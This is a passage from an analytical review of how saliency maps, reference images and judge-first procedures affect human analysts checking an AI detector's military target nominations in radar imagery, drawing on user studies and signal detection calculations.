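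Displays also tend to scale each map so that its highest value gets the strongest colour. A peak total of 2.2 in one map would then look as red as a peak total of 0.02 in another, so the colour is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. Grad-CAM also replaces negative totals with zero, so the analyst can't see which parts of the picture counted against the label.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, show a real error of this kind. A network wrongly found a train in a photograph, and the map highlighted edges near the bottom that looked like rails. The map correctly showed the source of the mistake, and a person could use it because anyone can see in a photograph that the edges are not rails. A map over our truck would highlight the pipes just as correctly, but the analyst would still struggle to tell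 them from a launch tube because the two look alike on radar.

Maps are more useful when they highlight the wrong part of an image. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. The classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow. Seeing the maps lowered participants' trust in it, as the researchers intended. If the map for our nomination highlighted the farm track but not the truck, the analyst would have a similar reason for doubt, although the object could still be a launcher.

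### Sanity checks

A map can also fail to reflect the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Either change removes what the network had learned about the objects, so the maps should change too. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but some other methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. Those methods mostly traced edges in the image, so they would outline a truck convincingly whatever label the detector had given it.

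Target recognition researchers have since taken up these checks. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, applied several map methods to six networks that recognise ten types of military ground vehicle in radar images. The networks had learned from simulated images and labelled between 87% and 94% of the real ones correctly. Bauer and colleagues describe four properties to measure:

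- Faithfulness: whether the highlighted pixels actually affect the network's output.
- Robustness: whether a trivial change to the image leaves the map much the same.
- Complexity: whether the map is concise enough to read.
- Randomization: whether the map changes when someone scrambles the network's weights.

They used the software's default settings and write that the best settings for radar need further research. They also cite a warning from Rudin and colleagues that an image with a wrong label can have much the same map as a similar image with a right one. If so, a map could pass all four tests and still not help an analyst reject a wrong nomination, because the tests measure the link between the map and the network, not whether the network is right.

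### Radar images

People can usually name what a highlighted region shows in a photograph, but this is much harder in a radar image. A small metal corner can return a stronger echo than a truck's whole cab, because the radar pulse bounces twice and goes straight back to the aircraft. The top of a tall object can appear shifted towards the radar. If the truck turns by a few degrees, some bright points vanish and others appear. So a red patch over three bright dots might mark the end of a launch tube or a bracket on a pipe rack.

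Highlights outside the vehicle are also ambiguous. A vehicle blocks the radar beam and leaves a dark shadow on the ground behind it, and the shadow's length and outline hold information about the vehicle's height and shape. A map that highlights the ground beside the truck could therefore come from a network that uses shadows well, or from one that trained on launchers parked at a single test site and learned what the soil there looks like. The two maps could be the same, even though only the first network deserves any trust.

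Researchers often grade a map by how well its highlighted region falls on the object of interest. Bauer and colleagues object that a network may rely on features an expert would not expect, so a map can look wrong to the expert and still be valid. An analyst who rejects nominations with oddly placed maps will sometimes reject real launchers.

The methods that compute highlighted regions rest on assumptions that suit photographs better than radar images. Integrated gradients starts from a blank image, and a black image is a reasonable blank for photographs. In radar, however, black means that no echo came back, as with smooth water or shadow, so a black image still depicts something. Perturbation methods cover part of the image and measure how far the network's score drops. A flat grey square in a grainy radar image is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the square itself may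 cause the drop, rather than the loss of what it covers.

### What 68 user studies found

Müller's review covers experiments in which people did a task with saliency maps from real networks. Of the 68 studies, 47 compared the maps with a display without them. Twenty-six of these found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The numbers add up to more than 47 because one study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. Müller warns against reading much into the totals, since a study counts the same whether its effect was large or small.

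The results depended mainly on the task. In just over half of the studies, people had to understand the machine, for instance by predicting its label or finding out whether it relied on a bias. Maps often helped with this, and Müller found the most consistent benefits when people were looking for biases. Engineers therefore have good reason to look through several hundred maps before a detector goes into service, because they might discover that it recognises launchers by the soil.

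In later experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, people decided whether to recommend a classifier for sale. Maps helped them rate a classifier lower when it relied on a false association, but not when it was labelling kinds of image it had never trained on. With those unfamiliar images, people tended to ignore the maps and go by the labels. The pipe truck was also a kind of image the classifier had never trained on.

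An analyst reviewing a nomination has the other kind of task, judging the picture. Müller found little evidence that maps help with this, whether the pictures were easy or hard, and the few benefits appeared only when the machine was right. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, maps made doctors' diagnoses more accurate when patients had the disease, but also led doctors to diagnose it in patients who did not. A lower criterion for diagnosing the disease would produce the same pattern.

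The study in the review closest to radar target recognition used sonar images of mines. Richard and colleagues (2023) found that maps did not make experts more accurate, and Müller lists the experiment among those in which working with maps took extra time or effort.

Müller's explanation is that a saliency map shows where the relevant features are, but not how the network interpreted them. Knowing where to look helps in a search, and she cites older research in which correct highlighting made targets easier to find. In target review, though, a box on the screen already marks where to look. Maps also became less useful as the features that separate two categories became more alike, and in one study they made people worse at predicting the machine's label when it had mistaken one thing for another that looked similar. Pipes and launch tubes are a difficult case because they look alike.

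Better maps might not fix the problem. Several researchers deliberately gave people badly placed maps and found little effect on their performance. In one experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, well-placed maps led people to agree with the machine whether it was right or wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lai and Tan that highlighting words in a text increased people's trust in the machine, even when the researchers had picked the words at random.

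Only eight of the review's 68 studies used images that normally take an expert to read. Six of those used medical images, one used sonar and one used chess positions, so none used satellite or radar images. Six studies tested experts in the subject of the images. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical test of people's performance.

A display could also name the features it marks. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* illustrates this with a 2025 scenario in which an officer guards a military camp with the help of an airborne camera. The system detects people moving east of the camp. Its explanation lists "playing" and "running" with similar confidence and "digging" somewhat lower, and the officer concludes that they are children at play. The officer can also put off the decision until more information arrives. The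 scenario is invented, and it works out well because "playing" is on the system's list. If the list had held only hostile activities, the system could have wrongly identified the children as burying a bomb and given the officer an explanation to support that.

### Accepting and rejecting labels on photographs

In one of the studies Müller reviewed, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) gave people a task much like target review. Participants saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a saliency map or three reference images. The researchers had altered some of the photographs to fool the classifier.

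| Shown in addition to the label and score | Accuracy, everyday objects | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map made by covering parts of the image | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of eye-catching areas, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three reference images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM did no better than a map that contained no information about the classifier. Reference images gave the largest gain on everyday objects, 3.7 points, but lowered accuracy on dog breeds by 4.5 points. Müller suggests that the maps led people who did not know the breeds to agree with the machine. Reference images could have the same effect, since an unfamiliar dog looks much like three others of a similar breed. Launchers are everyday objects to some analysts, but telling a launcher from a pipe truck in a radar image is much more like telling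 two similar dog breeds apart.

The loss on dog breeds could come from people accepting more wrong labels or rejecting more right ones. Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at acceptance more directly in HIVE, a set of tests in which participants saw labels with maps and said whether they agreed. According to Müller, the maps led people to accept wrong labels, probably because the maps for right and wrong labels looked almost the same. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) summarise the same research as showing that explanations raised people's confidence without consistently helping them tell right labels from wrong.

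HIVE found a more favourable result in another task, where people saw four possible labels, each with its own map, and had to pick the right one. They did better than chance. But the researchers had replaced the names of the labels with "class 1", "class 2" and so on, so people had only the maps to go by. Doing better than chance is also a low standard, and Müller notes that some combinations of map method and machine accuracy did not meet it.

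Wazzan and colleagues tested explanation maps in TraffickCam, a tool used in human trafficking investigations. It helps analysts identify the hotel room in a picture, such as an online advertisement. The user submits the picture and gets a long list of similar rooms, but many of the closest matches come from the wrong hotel. In the experiment, one group could press a button on any result to see a map showing which parts of the two pictures had produced the match.

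In one example from the study, the map highlights a decorative scarf across the foot of each bed. On a closer look, the scarves have different stripes, so the map directs the user to a detail that proves the match wrong. The lamps also have different shapes, but the map doesn't highlight them. Highlighting could help target review in the same way if the image is sharp enough to show the difference between the two objects.

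The maps did not help often enough to change accuracy or confidence across four rooms, two easy and two hard. People who understood image search well did better than the others and used the maps less, mainly to verify results near the top of the list. Within this group, those who had the maps were less confident than those who did not.

Wazzan and colleagues recruited 54 people at a university and analysed 45, with 26 in the group without maps and 19 in the group with them. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. The researchers excluded seven people who had the button but never pressed it, more than a quarter of those with access to an explanation. Those seven may have been unusually confident or unusually careless, so excluding them makes the two groups harder to compare.

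### An experiment in which explanations made people more doubtful

Most explanations in these studies made people readier to agree with the machine. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) found the reverse in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Participants saw a photograph and two labels and predicted which label the machine had chosen. One group of 76 people saw nothing more, while another group of 66 also saw four reference images, two for each label, with saliency maps on all the pictures. Neither group learned which predictions were correct.

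In one example, the machine labelled a photograph of a barn with a weathervane "flagpole". Most people would expect it to answer "barn" because they would, but the map shows that the weathervane influenced the machine more than the building did. The software chose the reference images and maps by using a second network as a stand-in for the human learner. It favoured examples that led the stand-in to the same answer as the machine.

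| | No explanation | Maps and reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's right answers, correctly predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Machine's errors, correctly predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All predictions | 49.8% | 55.0% |

People with explanations spotted more of the machine's errors but also doubted more of its right answers. If we treat predicting that the machine was right as accepting its answer, the group averages give a d′ of about 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them, and a criterion of −0.75 without and −0.48 with. The change is almost entirely greater caution about accepting the machine's answers, since people with explanations were only slightly better at telling errors from right answers.

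Overall accuracy rose because the researchers included twice as many errors as right answers. If the machine had been right 80% of the time, the same rates would have given 75% correct predictions without explanations and 72% with them.

Participants also did not see the machine's answer before predicting. An analyst always sees the label, which may cancel the extra doubt.

Yang and colleagues found that the maps were most useful for revealing errors in familiar categories, where people knew which features should matter, while the reference images were most useful for helping people predict right answers in unfamiliar categories. An experienced radar analyst might therefore get more from a map and a new analyst more from reference images, but the new analyst's benefit would come on nominations that are already right.

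Alqaraawi and colleagues ran a similar test with 64 people, who predicted whether a network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. Everyone saw example images. People who also had maps on the examples predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without maps and 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the groups is less than one correct prediction in 14.

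### How software chooses reference images

Software usually picks reference images by similarity, and it takes the measure of similarity from the detector itself. Just before the final layer, the network has turned each picture into a long list of numbers. Alqaraawi and colleagues compared these lists by their cosine similarity, which for two lists a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. If each list had only two numbers, a truck at (3, 4) and a launcher at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A tank at (0, 5) would have a similarity to the truck of 20/25, or 0.80, so the display would show the launcher.

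But these numbers come from the same network that made the mistake. If it confuses pipes with a launch tube, its numbers for the truck will be much like those for a launcher. The search will then return launchers, probably those photographed from an angle at which the tube looks most like a load of pipes. The reference images would look like independent support for the label even though they repeat the same error, as with the shared intercept described earlier. The search also can't return a pipe truck if there isn't one in the collection.

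Many displays would make this worse by showing only reference images that carry the machine's label. Three pictures of launchers that resemble the truck show the analyst that a launcher can look like this, but the analyst also needs to know how often a pipe truck does. Suppose that 60% of launchers and 30% of pipe trucks look like this from the same angle, which gives the resemblance a likelihood ratio of only 2. In the valley where one candidate in ten is a launcher, the resemblance raises the odds that the truck is a launcher from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%, however convincing the three pictures look.

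The example images in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment were more balanced. For each picture, participants saw six images that the network had labelled correctly, three in which it had missed the object, and three in which it had found an object that was not there. The last group would be the most valuable in target review. If the reference collection included analysts' past rejections, the display could show the most similar earlier false alarm, perhaps a truck full of pipes, beside the most similar real launcher. In pilot tests, however, participants who saw too many examples looked at only a random few, so the false alarm would have to be among the first.

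Designers may hesitate to show such contrasts because they make the machine look worse. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai and colleagues on software that recognises sketches. Seeing typical examples of the intended object raised people's opinion of the system's ability. Seeing similar examples from different categories did not always do so, possibly because the comparison exposed the system's limits. An analyst who has to reject wrong nominations needs to see those limits.

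A display can also show which parts of a reference image match the new one. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen built classifiers that match parts of a new image to parts of known ones, base the label on those matches, and show them to the user. In a large study with everyday objects and birds, people found these explanations more useful than plain nearest neighbours. The classifiers were one to four points more accurate than standard ones on unfamiliar kinds of data, and one or two points less accurate on familiar kinds. For our truck, the display might link the pipes to a launch tube in one picture and leave the cab without a match, giving the analyst a specific mismatch to examine.

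Reference images generally did better than maps in the studies Müller reviewed, and combinations of the two did better than maps alone. Cau and colleagues (2023) found one exception, relevant to a pipe truck with a high score, in which people were more accurate with maps than with examples when the machine was wrong but certain. In the same research, though, maps led people to agree more with the machine's uncertain answers and less with its confident ones, whereas a confidence score is meant to do the reverse.

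### Wrong explanations

An explanation can be wrong even when the label is right. The detector might correctly label an object as a launcher while the highlighted region covers a nearby shed, or the reference images might show a different model of launcher. An analyst who relies on the explanation could then reject a real target.

Such errors could arise wherever people use these displays. Morrison and colleagues list assessing building damage in satellite images among the serious tasks that people already share with AI, and they caution that this collaboration does not guarantee better decisions. In another experiment, they gave 136 people a bird identification task in which some of the explanations were incorrect. The wrong explanations and people's knowledge of birds both affected how much people relied on the machine and how well they did with its help.

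Expertise could help or hurt target analysts. When a launcher is correctly labeled but the reference image shows the wrong model, an analyst who knows launchers well will notice the error and may reject the correct label. A less knowledgeable analyst will miss the error and accept the label. If the object were a pipe truck mislabeled as a launcher, the expert's suspicion would lead to the right decision and the other analyst would accept a wrong label. An evaluation therefore has to include correct labels with wrong explanations, or it will count the wrong labels that experts reject but not the real launchers they reject for the same reason.

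### Counting the machine's errors in a radar test

None of these experiments tested saliency maps or reference images on satellite or radar pictures. Researchers who ran such a test might ask people how they reached each answer, to find what share of the errors came from accepting a wrong machine suggestion. To calculate how often people rejected wrong suggestions, they would also need to know how many the machine made. Suppose people made 20 errors on 100 radar images, and 12 of those (60%) came from accepting a wrong suggestion. People rejected 8 wrong suggestions (40%) if the machine was wrong on 20 images, but 28 (70%) if it was wrong on 40.

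## Making analysts judge before they see the machine's case

An analyst usually gets the label, the score and any explanation together with the image. The display could hold some of this back until the analyst has looked at the image without it, or prompt the analyst to consider what else the object might be. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. They have made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but people who never saw the advice did better still. Forcing functions also take time, and most would not fit into a review that allows 30 seconds per nomination.

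### What a first answer protects

If the analyst first reads "missile launcher, 87%", that number can become the starting point, and looking at the image only adjusts it. Psychologists call this anchoring. When people record an estimate before they see the machine's, researchers can measure how far the machine moved them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

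An analyst who first gives the truck a 40% chance of being a launcher, then sees the machine's 87% and settles on 60%, has moved 20 of the 47 percentage points towards the machine's score, a weight of 0.43. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and a study in which family doctors moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Moving halfway can be reasonable if the advice is independent of the first estimate, but it is too far if the same bright pipes misled both the analyst and the detector.

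A recorded first answer also shows when the machine changed the analyst's mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the analyst relied on the machine or reached the same answer independently. Judging first also offers little protection when both are wrong from the start, such as when both mistake the pipes for a launch tube.

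A further difficulty in target review is that the nomination itself reveals part of the machine's answer. Even if the display replaces "missile launcher, 87%" with a plain marker, an analyst who knows that the queue holds only suspected launchers can guess the label. To prevent this, the software could mix in objects it did not nominate. If these made up one in five of the objects shown, an analyst with 20 nominations an hour would have to judge 25 objects, with 144 seconds for each instead of 180.

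### Three ways of holding back advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested forcing functions on 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one.

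Two ordinary displays showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. One of them added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation in other ways:

- Participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the advice, while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
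- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person picked the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: person picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 36% to 52%. About half of those rejections led to another wrong ingredient. That matters less in target review, because an analyst can reject "launcher" without knowing what the object is. But people without the AI picked the right ingredient far more often on these questions, so the wrong advice still did considerable harm.

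Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people with forcing must have accepted slightly less of the good advice. The averages imply that they accepted about 67% of it, compared with 72% for people with ordinary displays. Those rates give a d′ of roughly 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without, and a criterion of about −0.2 instead of −0.5. These are crude estimates for a task with ten options, but they suggest that forcing made people both more cautious and better at telling good advice from bad.

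The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether recording an answer works better than waiting. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary displays (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They were also slightly less keen to use them often, but not significantly so. Across the experiment, higher trust in a design and a stronger preference for it were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A unit that chose its display by asking analysts which one they liked could easily choose the one with which they wrongly accept the most pipe trucks.

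Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. On questions the AI got wrong, fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among those people and from 3% to 6% among the others, and the second rise was not statistically significant. But a fully correct answer required picking both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement. The two groups gained almost equally at picking the right ingredient, which is closer to spotting a wrong label.

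### What judging first costs in time

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured how long participants took as well as their errors. Participants used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the first experiment, 159 people each worked some blocks with a timer that recommended 60 seconds per alien and some without it.

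| | Time per alien | Poor advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 48 s | 51% | 74% |
| No timer, own answer first | 65 s | 37% | 75% |
| Timer, advice first | 39 s | 56% | 72% |
| Timer, own answer first | 56 s | 42% | 75% |

"Poor advice" includes the second-best medicines. Judging first took 17 seconds longer, with or without the timer. That difference was significant, but the paper reports no significant difference between these two groups in accepting poor advice.

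People who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so in a second experiment 316 people each worked either entirely with it or entirely without it. Without the timer, whether people judged before or after seeing the advice made no significant difference to time, accuracy or acceptance of poor advice. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were faster than people who judged first, but accepted significantly more poor advice. They also accepted more than people who saw the advice first without a timer. Judging first therefore seems most useful when people are in a hurry and have the least time to do it.

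People who accepted a lot of poor advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. A unit that records analysts' first answers could identify those who most often abandon correct ones and require only them to judge first.

Judging first could also make analysts too attached to their own answers. Swaroop and colleagues mention research suggesting that experts pay less attention to advice after working out an answer themselves. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. This is a correlation, and people may have taken longer over the cases that confused them.

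### Advice on request

A display can put the score and explanation behind a button. Having to click may encourage the analyst to form a question, such as "what did the software detect on the rear deck?", before seeing the answer. An analyst who doesn't click loses no time.

How often analysts open the machine's case will depend on their circumstances. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for advice much less often when money depended on their answers. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), people planning simulated strikes used the automation more often as time ran short. Target analysts face both high stakes and time pressure, so neither result predicts what they will do. If time pressure has the stronger effect, they will open the machine's case most often when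 they have the least time to check it.

The 2026 study also found that AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong. That answer is valuable in target review because it can justify asking for a second radar pass. A judge-first screen should offer "cannot tell" beside "launcher" and "not a launcher", and record the analyst's choice before the machine's label appears.

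### A second label, or several smaller questions

Showing analysts the strongest alternative label should make them compare two objects instead of only asking "is this a launcher?" Splitting the decision into parts should make them examine details that a quick overall impression can miss. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested both the two-answer display described earlier and a split version on the same 122 low-confidence questions, which included logic problems, fact searches and judgements about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

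| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| With the model's two best answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| With the question split up | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The two answers gave a significant benefit only when the model was right. This may be because people adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They also tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Showing the labels side by side in random order might reduce this tendency, but the study didn't test that.

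For our truck, the second label would be "tank". Comparing a launcher with a tank won't help the analyst see that the truck is carrying pipes, and ruling out the tank could make "launcher" look more certain. The procedure needs an alternative that people confuse with the target, so engineers would have to add "truck with a long load" to the list of labels or let the analyst type in another label.

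Splitting the questions did not produce the same one-sided benefit, but it did not improve accuracy either. The model divided each question into about nine parts on average and passed a fifth of them to people, mostly those it was unsure of. The researchers suggest that people were less prone to overreliance because they did not see the model's answers, yet they also describe a screen that showed each part with the model's proposed answer. The model wrote the final answer itself, so the experiment also can't show how well people would combine the parts.

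Much of the poor result came from the questions about suspicious assistants, where the split version scored zero because the model's questions covered the content of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never the assistant's behaviour. On the remaining questions, people were right about 25% of the time alone, 31% with split questions and 33% with two answers. Target review could fail in the same way. An analyst could correctly report the vehicle's length, number of axles and distance from the track without anyone asking whether a pipe truck would fit the same description.

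### Looking for evidence against the nomination

As with explanations, a question is useful only if its answer tends to differ between launchers and pipe trucks, so asking about the long cylinder would not help. Suppose the bright line splits into several parallel lines for 70% of pipe trucks but only 5% of launchers, and the analyst checks whether it does. If it splits, the odds of a launcher are divided by 14, which would take a calibrated 87% down to 32%. If it doesn't, the odds are multiplied by about 3.2, which would raise the 87% to 95%. The display could require the analyst to choose and answer one such question before the "accept" button works.

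Doctors already use a similar procedure when they must rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Direct tests with AI advice are harder to find than some papers suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits earlier research with showing that people rely less on bad advice when they must consider why it might be wrong. It appears to refer to the meal experiment, but none of the three forcing designs reported there required this. *First Impressions* (2026) mentions a closer case, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate.

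The display could also present an objection to the nomination. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people took advice from several AIs at once. Unanimous advice led to conformity and overreliance, while a dissenting opinion reduced both. A targeting system could have a second model argue that the object is not a launcher. But if every nomination came with an objection, its presence would carry no information, and analysts would probably learn to click past it. To use the objection, they would need to read the argument and check it against the image, which takes longer than noticing that the advisers disagree.

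### Time pressure

Recording their own answer first doesn't fully protect people in a hurry from relying too much on a machine. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants said whether the faces belonged to the same person, saw a face recognition system's answer, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

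The system's help raised accuracy at every speed, most when people saw the faces only briefly. When the system was wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones at every speed. But the faces disappeared before people gave their first answer, so nobody could look again after a disagreement. A target display should keep the image on the screen, because much of the reason for judging first is to let analysts look again when the system disagrees with them. The system also made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much worse the problem gets with less viewing time.

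Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 pictures of tissue, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI. The participants did half of the pictures under time pressure. Overall, the AI improved their estimates. But in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the share of the AI's errors that had this effect must be higher.

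Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and led the experts to rely more on the AI. More experienced people relied on it less. Because the experts had given their own answers two weeks earlier, the study shows how the AI changed them but does not test judging first as a procedure.

Other results on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey (2020), who gave people 4.5 seconds to inspect each luggage X-ray in their time-pressure condition, as a case where people relied less on the aid when time was short. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research in which time pressure improved results. People with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while hurried people followed the aid and did as well as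 it or better.

That improvement would not reassure a unit that wants its analysts to catch errors, because people can match an aid's accuracy by accepting every recommendation it makes.

### Three minutes or 30 seconds

An analyst who reviews 20 nominations an hour has three minutes for each, and one who reviews 120 has 30 seconds. If looking at the image, reading the label and clicking takes 20 seconds, that leaves 160 seconds for anything else at the slower rate and 10 seconds at the faster one. The 17 seconds for judging first comes from the alien puzzles and the 30-second wait comes from the meal experiment, but the other times are guesses.

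| Procedure | Extra time | 20 an hour | 120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record an answer first | 17 s | Fits | Too slow |
| Wait for the advice | up to 30 s | Fits | Too slow |
| Open the score or explanation on request | 0–10 s | Fits | Fits |
| Compare with a second label | 10 s | Fits | Just fits |
| Answer one question that could refute the label | 45 s | Fits | Too slow |
| Answer four smaller questions | 60 s | Fits | Too slow |

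At 20 nominations an hour, the analyst could record an answer, compare a second label and answer a refuting question in 72 extra seconds, and still have almost a minute and a half to look for other images or intercepts. At 120 an hour, there is time only for comparing a second label or showing the machine's case on request, and there is little evidence that either helps people in a hurry reject wrong advice. The second label mostly helped when the model was right, and hurried analysts may request the machine's case every time.

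A shorter form of judging first might be practical. Hua and colleagues report that people under no time pressure usually match faces in five or six seconds. If analysts can form a first impression of a radar image that quickly, the software could require them to record it with a single key press before it shows the label. None of these experiments tested such a brief commitment on radar images, and an analyst who looks for only six seconds may well mistake the object for a launcher.

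The unit could also give some nominations more time than others. If analysts spent 20 seconds on each of the hour's 120 nominations, they would have 20 minutes left, enough to spend an extra minute on 20 of them. If scores were distributed as in the earlier example of 1,000 nominations and all 20 extra reviews went to objects scored at 40%, those reviews would cover about 12 of the hour's 25 wrong nominations. About three wrong nominations scored at 95% would get only the 20-second review.

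But if only low-scoring nominations go to slow review, the analyst can infer the score before judging the image. Adding five randomly chosen high-scoring nominations an hour would hide the score better, and would also test whether nominations scored at 95% are still right 95% of the time. It would not catch many errors, because at that rate only about one wrong nomination would be included every four hours.

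Changing the procedure from one nomination to the next may also affect the analyst. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, some people's display switched at random between showing advice first, requiring their own answer first and giving no advice. Under time pressure, they accepted 65% of the poor advice, more than people with either fixed order. In the second experiment, however, people under time pressure accepted less poor advice with the changing display than with advice always shown first. A unit would have to test a changing procedure on its own analysts.

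If all 120 nominations need the three-minute review, the unit needs six analysts rather than one. It could instead raise the display threshold until only 20 nominations an hour reach the screen, but then some real launchers would never appear.

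## How far the findings carry over to imagery and signals work

Most people in these experiments judged photographs, puzzles or strangers' incomes for small rewards, with the right answer often available within seconds. Target analysts' conditions differ, and more of the differences seem likely to lower the rejection rate than to raise it. Imagery analysts are better able to check a nomination than signals analysts, because they can often look at a vehicle again. A signals analyst usually has no similar way to check whether a phone's user belongs to an armed group.

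| | Experiments | Operational review | Likely push on the rejection rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong nominations | Mostly 15 to 40% | Rarely public, varies with place and target | Down where errors are rare, up where they are common | Fairly direct: Setter and colleagues' radar analysts marked more objects when they knew that 80% of the boxes were right, and fewer at 33% |
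| Rate of work | Often a minute or so per decision | Seconds to minutes | Down as the work speeds up | Mixed: Swaroop and colleagues found this when advice came first, but Rosbach and colleagues found larger errors and no more reversals |
| Feedback on outcomes | Often after every item | Late, disputed or missing | Down if scores run high | Indirect: a warning and ten practice answers reduced acceptance of wrong advice in Li and colleagues' experiments |
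| Cost of errors | Little or nothing | Dead civilians, or a launcher that survives to fire | Up or down, depending on which error the unit fears more | Indirect: Gardony and colleagues' soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy |
| Skill | Mostly novices | Trained analysts | Up, if training helps them recognise the object | Mixed: Rosbach and colleagues' more experienced experts relied less on the AI, but Setter and colleagues' experts still shifted their criterion |
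| Independent check, imagery | Easy with a maze, hard with a stranger's income | Often possible, given time and a second image | Up | Indirect, mostly from puzzles and text |
| Independent check, signals | Not tested | Often impossible | Down | None of these experiments used signals analysts |

### Why a rejection rate does not transfer

The share of wrong nominations and the cost of each error can change the rejection rate enormously, even if the analyst and the display stay the same. In signal detection theory, the criterion that keeps the total cost of errors lowest is

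c = ln[(share wrong × cost of passing on a wrong nomination) / (share right × cost of losing a right one)] / d′

The table gives the share of wrong nominations that the analyst from the earlier examples (d′ = 1.2) would reject if they always used the best criterion.

| Nominations that are right | Both errors equally bad | Passing on a wrong one five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 95% |
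| 80% | 29% | 78% |
| 95% | 3% | 30% |

The same person, looking just as carefully, could reject 95% of wrong nominations or 3% of them, depending on where they set their criterion. Analysts won't calculate a criterion, but Setter and colleagues' experts moved theirs in the direction the formula predicts. If analysts reject 60% of wrong nominations in a trial where 40% of nominations are wrong, a unit whose detector is wrong 5% of the time should expect a much lower rejection rate. A gain in d′ is more likely to carry over, provided the unit's images are about as hard to read as those in the trial.

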